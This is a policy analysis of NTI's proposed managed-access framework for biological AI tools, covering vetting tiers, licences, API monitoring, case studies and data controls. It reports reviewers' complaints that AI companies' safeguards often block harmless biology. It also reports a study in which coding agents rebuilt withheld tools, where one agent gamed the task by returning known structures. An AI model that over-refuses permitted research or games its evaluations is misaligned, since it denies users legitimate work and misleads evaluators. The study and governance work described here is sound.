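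Both applicants should easily qualify for API access to the gene-therapy model. A university address is enough for the academic group. The company can use its business address and, if the host has never heard of the company, a website that describes its work.

Deciding who may download the tool is harder. A member of the university group shows identification and a publication record. The company has no papers, so the host looks for public evidence that its mission is relevant, such as a description of its gene-therapy programme. A new company that keeps its plans secret may have no such evidence, but it can offer "a reasonable explanation", which someone has to decide whether to believe.

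Neither applicant has to document a project, because that requirement applies only to level 4 downloads. Applicants must give a reason for wanting the tool under the access table, but the checks suggested for level 3 cover only their identity, scientific standing and training. A developer who follows the list exactly could therefore give the university group the model without asking what it was for. A short statement of purpose would fill this gap, and a host could later compare it with the applicant's use of an API.

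The two applicants illustrate the main objection to such checks, which is that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer, poorer or less conventional ones, particularly in the Global South. Publications and conference attendance depend partly on money. If the developer had placed the gene-therapy model at level 4, a self-funded company might have had no grant documents or outside oversight to cite, leaving only a colleague's word as evidence. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests.

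Carter and Butchello take the objection seriously. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, one wanted a person rather than software to weigh the evidence, and another stressed free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. The lists therefore contain many alternatives and allow for an explanation. A human reviewer could recognise that a laboratory without a familiar name or a long publication list is doing serious work.

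Flexible criteria make the equity problem smaller than it would be under rigid rules, but they do not solve it. Carter and Butchello also want hosts to apply their criteria consistently and be able to defend them, which is harder when much depends on whether an explanation sounds reasonable. Reviewers may trust people who resemble themselves, and a dishonest applicant can prepare a plausible story. Written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would help, but the framework includes neither. It also has no figures on how many legitimate users such checks would turn away or how many malicious users they would stop.

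Stricter checks also do little to stop insiders, because a malicious member of a respected laboratory has the address, publications and colleagues that the checks look for. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can get past verification, authorisation and monitoring.

### Licences and monitoring

The last step concerns what users do once they have access. For downloadable tools, Carter and Butchello rely mainly on licences. A level 1 tool can have an ordinary open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. At level 2, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid further sharing.

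So if the university group downloads the gene-therapy model, it cannot pass a copy to a collaborator elsewhere, who has to apply separately. The same rule would prevent the small company from giving the model to a contractor. Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature at these levels instead of a ticked box, and adding clauses that require users to keep any guardrails in place. Standard licences for biological AI tools do not yet exist, so each developer has to write its own.

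A licence may deter an honest but careless user, but someone planning serious harm is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. If a copy leaks, the licence gives the developer grounds for complaint but does not retrieve the copy. For higher-risk tools, Carter and Butchello mention a technical alternative in which users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents them from exporting the model. This would suit a university group that needs to examine the gene-therapy model closely but not to keep it.

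With an API, the host can monitor use directly. Even a simple count of requests could reveal unusual behaviour, and the host could ask heavy users for more proof of who they are. It could also screen requests for features that raise concern or fall outside a tool's normal use. If the small company began using the gene-therapy model for unrelated work, the host could log the requests, ask for an explanation or refuse to return results. A few participants in NTI's project suggested involving law enforcement when warranted.

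Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods are underdeveloped. An unusual pattern may only mean that a scientist has started a new project, and too many alarms will annoy the legitimate users a host wants to attract. Monitoring also requires someone to read the logs and act on them. At level 3, the API checks cover little more than an email address and an affiliation, so most of the protection depends on that person.

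## Running managed access: developers, hosts, funders and AI companies

Whoever runs managed access needs staff to check applicants and read the logs. For a level 2 tool, this may involve only a registration form and a brief check of the applicant's institution. Carter and Butchello think some developers would struggle to sustain even that, especially where money is short or staff change often. At levels 3 and 4, staff also have to assess applicants' identities, careers and project plans for as long as the tool is available. Many academic developers have no funding for this work and no colleagues who know how to do it.

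### Six organisations and what access costs them

The framework describes six organisations or groups, without naming them, that had restricted access to their biological data or tools or were considering it.

| Organisation | What it holds | How it controls access | What it finds hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | Data and a tool from a study of DNA synthesis screening | Planned tiers, with checks on identity, affiliation and reason, and a signed agreement | Staff time for each applicant, legal fees, export controls |
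| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI tools | Request by email, then a password and an API key | Legal and hosting fees, liability, contributors who want different licences |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Data, design tools and systems that include experiments | Some resources fully public, some for vetted collaborators, some only on supervised visits | A scientific culture that favours openness |
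| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and AI tools | Still in planning, with contracts for the groups it funds | Governance across countries and types of data |
| Funder and developer of health research tools | Databases and foundation models | Some smaller models already public; an API for users with academic credentials under consideration | Little guidance on risk or suitable restrictions |
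| Group at a US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Federal agencies request scenarios, and staff run them and brief the agencies | Few journals that will publish the work |

The small organisations worried mostly about money and time. The foundation spent heavily on lawyers because one licence did not suit all its data contributors. It had so far dealt mainly with people it knew, so it had not needed a formal check on users. The small international organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant.

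The national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and staff, and procedures for vetting outsiders, but people abroad may not trust them. One interviewee warned that a platform run by a US institution might not work for tools intended for users around the world, and some thought a US government host could put off foreign scientists and developers. So the institutions best equipped to run managed access may be badly placed to serve researchers in poorer countries, whom NTI's equity principle should protect.

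Funding also did not help developers determine how dangerous a tool was. The biodefence laboratory consulted outside experts case by case because it knew of no established method for assessing risk. The group with the epidemic model had an easier time only because its government sponsor told it to restrict access.

Three of the six schemes were still plans, and the foundation's controls mainly protect its contributors' right to publish first. Only the two national laboratory cases show security restrictions in operation, and those apply to vetted collaborators and federal agencies. The cases are useful for learning what it takes to set up managed access, but they offer little evidence on how to check thousands of strangers.

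### Sharing the work on a platform

Carter and Butchello want developers to share the work of managing access through platforms. They use "platform" to mean both the computers that hold the tools and the body that sets the rules for using them. A funder or research collaboration could run a platform for its own members. This would suit high-risk tools because the operator would already know many of the users and their projects. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. An independent platform open to scientists generally would suit lower-risk tools, and it could attract users by letting them compare similar tools in one place.

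Interviewees expected such platforms to be expensive. A host has to pay for computing, build the APIs, maintain the software and support users. The framework doesn't estimate these costs, so funders have little basis for budgeting.

NTI divides the work as follows:

- **Developers** should consider biosecurity while they are still designing a tool, match access to its risk and record what they learn.
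- **Platforms** should apply clear and consistent criteria, offer easy-to-use APIs with oversight, and help developers keep tools up to date.
- **Funders** should offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed access procedures. They should also pay for new platforms where needed, standard licences, better monitoring methods and aids for checking users.

The offer of computing is the cleverest of these requests because it gives developers something in return for their trouble. But developers can also avoid hosting costs by publishing the model and letting users run it themselves, so the subsidy would have to cover those costs for years.

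NTI has asked less of governments on managed access. Carter and Butchello want them to create incentives for adoption, but only as managed access becomes more common. When the US government sought ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, NTI recommended prioritizing safeguards where AI and biology meet. NTI has also supported legislation on DNA orders. Teran welcomed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026. The bill would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers, but it would not restrict what tool developers release or to whom.

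### What providers already do

Several providers already restrict access. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 and offered a server but did not release the code. Scientists objected that they could not properly check the work or build on it. In November, DeepMind released the code and let academic users apply for the weights. Carter and Butchello still described separate access to the server and the weights in January 2026.

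The restriction did not keep the capability scarce for long. Teran reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, appeared six months after AlphaFold 3. Its developers reached comparable performance with a quarter of the computing power.

EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and published a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. The Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative, which has since acquired the company, could close the API but could not withdraw the published model.

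On Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, developers can require users to register and accept a licence before downloading, but the setting is optional. Companies such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio sell access to hosted biological tools through simple interfaces. Carter and Butchello think these companies' practices may meet some of the same needs, although the companies did not build the services to reduce biosecurity risks. An account gives the host a record of use, but customers don't have to be scientists to buy access.

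The clearest biosecurity example is a study in *Science* by Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which tested how well DNA screening detected sequences that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers concluded that some of their data and tools could help people get around screening, so they released the material in tiers. The small international organisation in NTI's case studies describes very similar material and is probably part of the same example. The study's publication shows that a leading journal will accept restricted release when researchers can point to a specific danger, which most developers of general-purpose tools can't do.

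### Openness and the argument for hosting

Publishing a whole tool is good for science because peer reviewers can examine it, other groups can reproduce the results, and anyone can improve it. Released code can also remain available after the grant that paid for it ends, while a hosted tool goes offline when the host stops paying. Most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools, and several of NTI's interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back.

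Carter and Butchello accept these needs but argue that APIs also improve equity, because scientists who cannot run released code can use hosted tools. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, a hosted collection of bioinformatics tools, as an example.

NTI's own later research weakens part of this reply. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* appear every six months and combine published work with the views of about 10 to 20 experts. According to the spring 2026 scan, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible. A researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes, runs and corrects the code. The scan also cites a study that found language models gave substantial help with biology tasks done on a computer.

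If an agent can get released code running, users have less need of a host's expertise, but they still need computing power. Interviewees told NTI that the AI companies' safeguards often blocked harmless biology, so a hosted tool with predictable rules might still be easier for some scientists. NTI's reply now holds better for large models that are expensive to run than for small ones that fit on a laboratory's own machine. The scan doesn't count how many new users the agents have brought in, so the size of the change is uncertain.

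Agents may also undermine access restrictions by rebuilding tools that developers have withheld. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested this for the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They gave four coding agents the abstract or full text of a paper about a biological AI tool, along with training data. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to build a tool that performed a selected function of the original.

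The results varied with the tool:

- **A closed-source tool for designing molecules:** all four agents matched or nearly matched the original on the share of valid molecules, with average scores between 99.2 and 101.6 percent of the original's.
- **ProteinMPNN:** the best agent, with the full paper, averaged 109.5 percent of the released model's score. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute the excess to heavy optimisation for that one measure, and do not consider the rebuilt tool better overall.
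- **RFdiffusion3:** no agent clearly reproduced even the limited function in the test. One scored well by returning known protein structures, which was a failure at the task.

An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. For ProteinMPNN, the average score was 84.5 percent with only the abstract and 92.2 percent with the full paper, so a developer would have gained little protection by publishing only an abstract.

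These were single functions, and producing valid molecules is a fairly easy target. Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, an open tool from 2022, from their own training. A monitoring model found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts. Still, Muthupandiyan and colleagues reasonably conclude that withholding code is not enough to control a tool's capabilities. However, the agents were given the training data, which a developer can sometimes withhold.

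### Checking people or guarding data

One of NTI's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling that data through five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter rules for more hazardous data. Controls at BDL-1 include audit logs, limits on the rate of API requests and records of what users intend. For the highest levels, they recommend trusted research environments, which are secure systems where the operator checks credentials, monitors use continuously and inspects results before they leave.

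Feldman and colleagues, also in 2026, proposed controlling access by user, with a three-tier customer identification scheme. Hosts have to carry out the checks, and each new host has to repeat them unless hosts agree to share them. The checks also no longer restrict users once they can download or rebuild the tool. Under data controls, the work falls to the organisations that hold the sensitive data, which may be fewer and better funded than the hosts. Data controls could also slow someone who rebuilds a tool with a coding agent. But they cannot recall data that is already public, and a model may fill some of the gaps by learning from harmless examples, as the OpenFold experiment suggested for protein shapes.

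The two approaches mostly complement each other, because a trusted research environment also needs a way to decide who is qualified. NTI's framework already includes restrictions on both users and data, although its detailed guidance is about users. Four of the nine people behind the data proposal (Allison Berke, Moritz Hanke, Jassi Pannu and Toby Webster) also contributed to NTI's framework.

### Restricted products from AI companies

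Large AI companies have the staff and computing power that university laboratories lack, and they have begun to sell restricted products for biology. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, as a research preview for approved users. NTI lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early partners. A plugin connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. Yassif, Teran and Palmer report in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that Anthropic has a trusted-access programme for Claude Science.

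These programmes resemble the API column of NTI's access table. The early partners OpenAI has named are established organisations, which legitimacy checks tend to favour. NTI worries that such programmes, together with private datasets, will concentrate advanced capabilities in a few companies and make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

A large budget does not guarantee that a developer can control who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to vetted cybersecurity partners, and reports of unauthorised access followed within days.

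Yassif and colleagues contrast the large AI companies, whose safeguards they call imperfect but real, with the developers of biological AI tools, who have almost none. An often-quoted survey result is consistent with this: 3 percent of 375 tools, or about 11, had any safeguard. But that figure is a poor measure of danger because the survey included harmless tools along with worrying ones. The share of level 3 and 4 tools with safeguards would be more useful.

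NTI has developed a new screen for biodesign tools that design binders. It checks the target protein a user submits rather than trying to interpret the finished design. Checking the target is easier because experts can list concerning targets in advance. Yassif and colleagues present the screen as an early proof of concept whose list of targets needs more work, and they suggest using it alongside trusted access.

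### Evidence of adoption

There is no clear evidence that any developer or platform has adopted NTI's framework. NTI still described it as "proposed" on 17 September 2026. Two months earlier, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, noted that user verification "has not been systematically deployed for AI biosecurity". A company could follow the framework without mentioning it. The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic broadly resemble it, but vetting customers is an old idea, and both companies could have arrived at it without NTI.

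The nearest thing to uptake is a research prototype from the Vellore Institute of Technology in India. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that reviews an AI agent's plan for editing a human genome and then allows, flags or refuses it. The design is based on NTI's guardrails and includes signed design records and tiered access. In testing, the software refused none of 288 legitimate plans, although these came from only three templates. The software does not verify users, which is the hardest part of managed access, but it has a place to connect a service that does.

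In summer 2026, NTI and Concordia AI launched an evaluation group with organisations from China, the European Union, the UK and the US. The group plans to compare published methods for testing what AI systems can do in biology, then agree on common terms and a minimum set of details to report. Two tests can give different results because of how the testers set them up, and readers may wrongly attribute the difference to the models. Better reporting could help a host use somebody else's results when grading a tool.

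The group's reporting conventions will be voluntary and will not specify how much risk a host should accept. Several experts told NTI for the spring scan that the field had produced many evaluations without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Two of the six case-study organisations worried about their liability for the data and tools they share. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* calls on biosecurity, insurance and legal specialists to work out how to prevent harm and who should be held responsible if it occurs.
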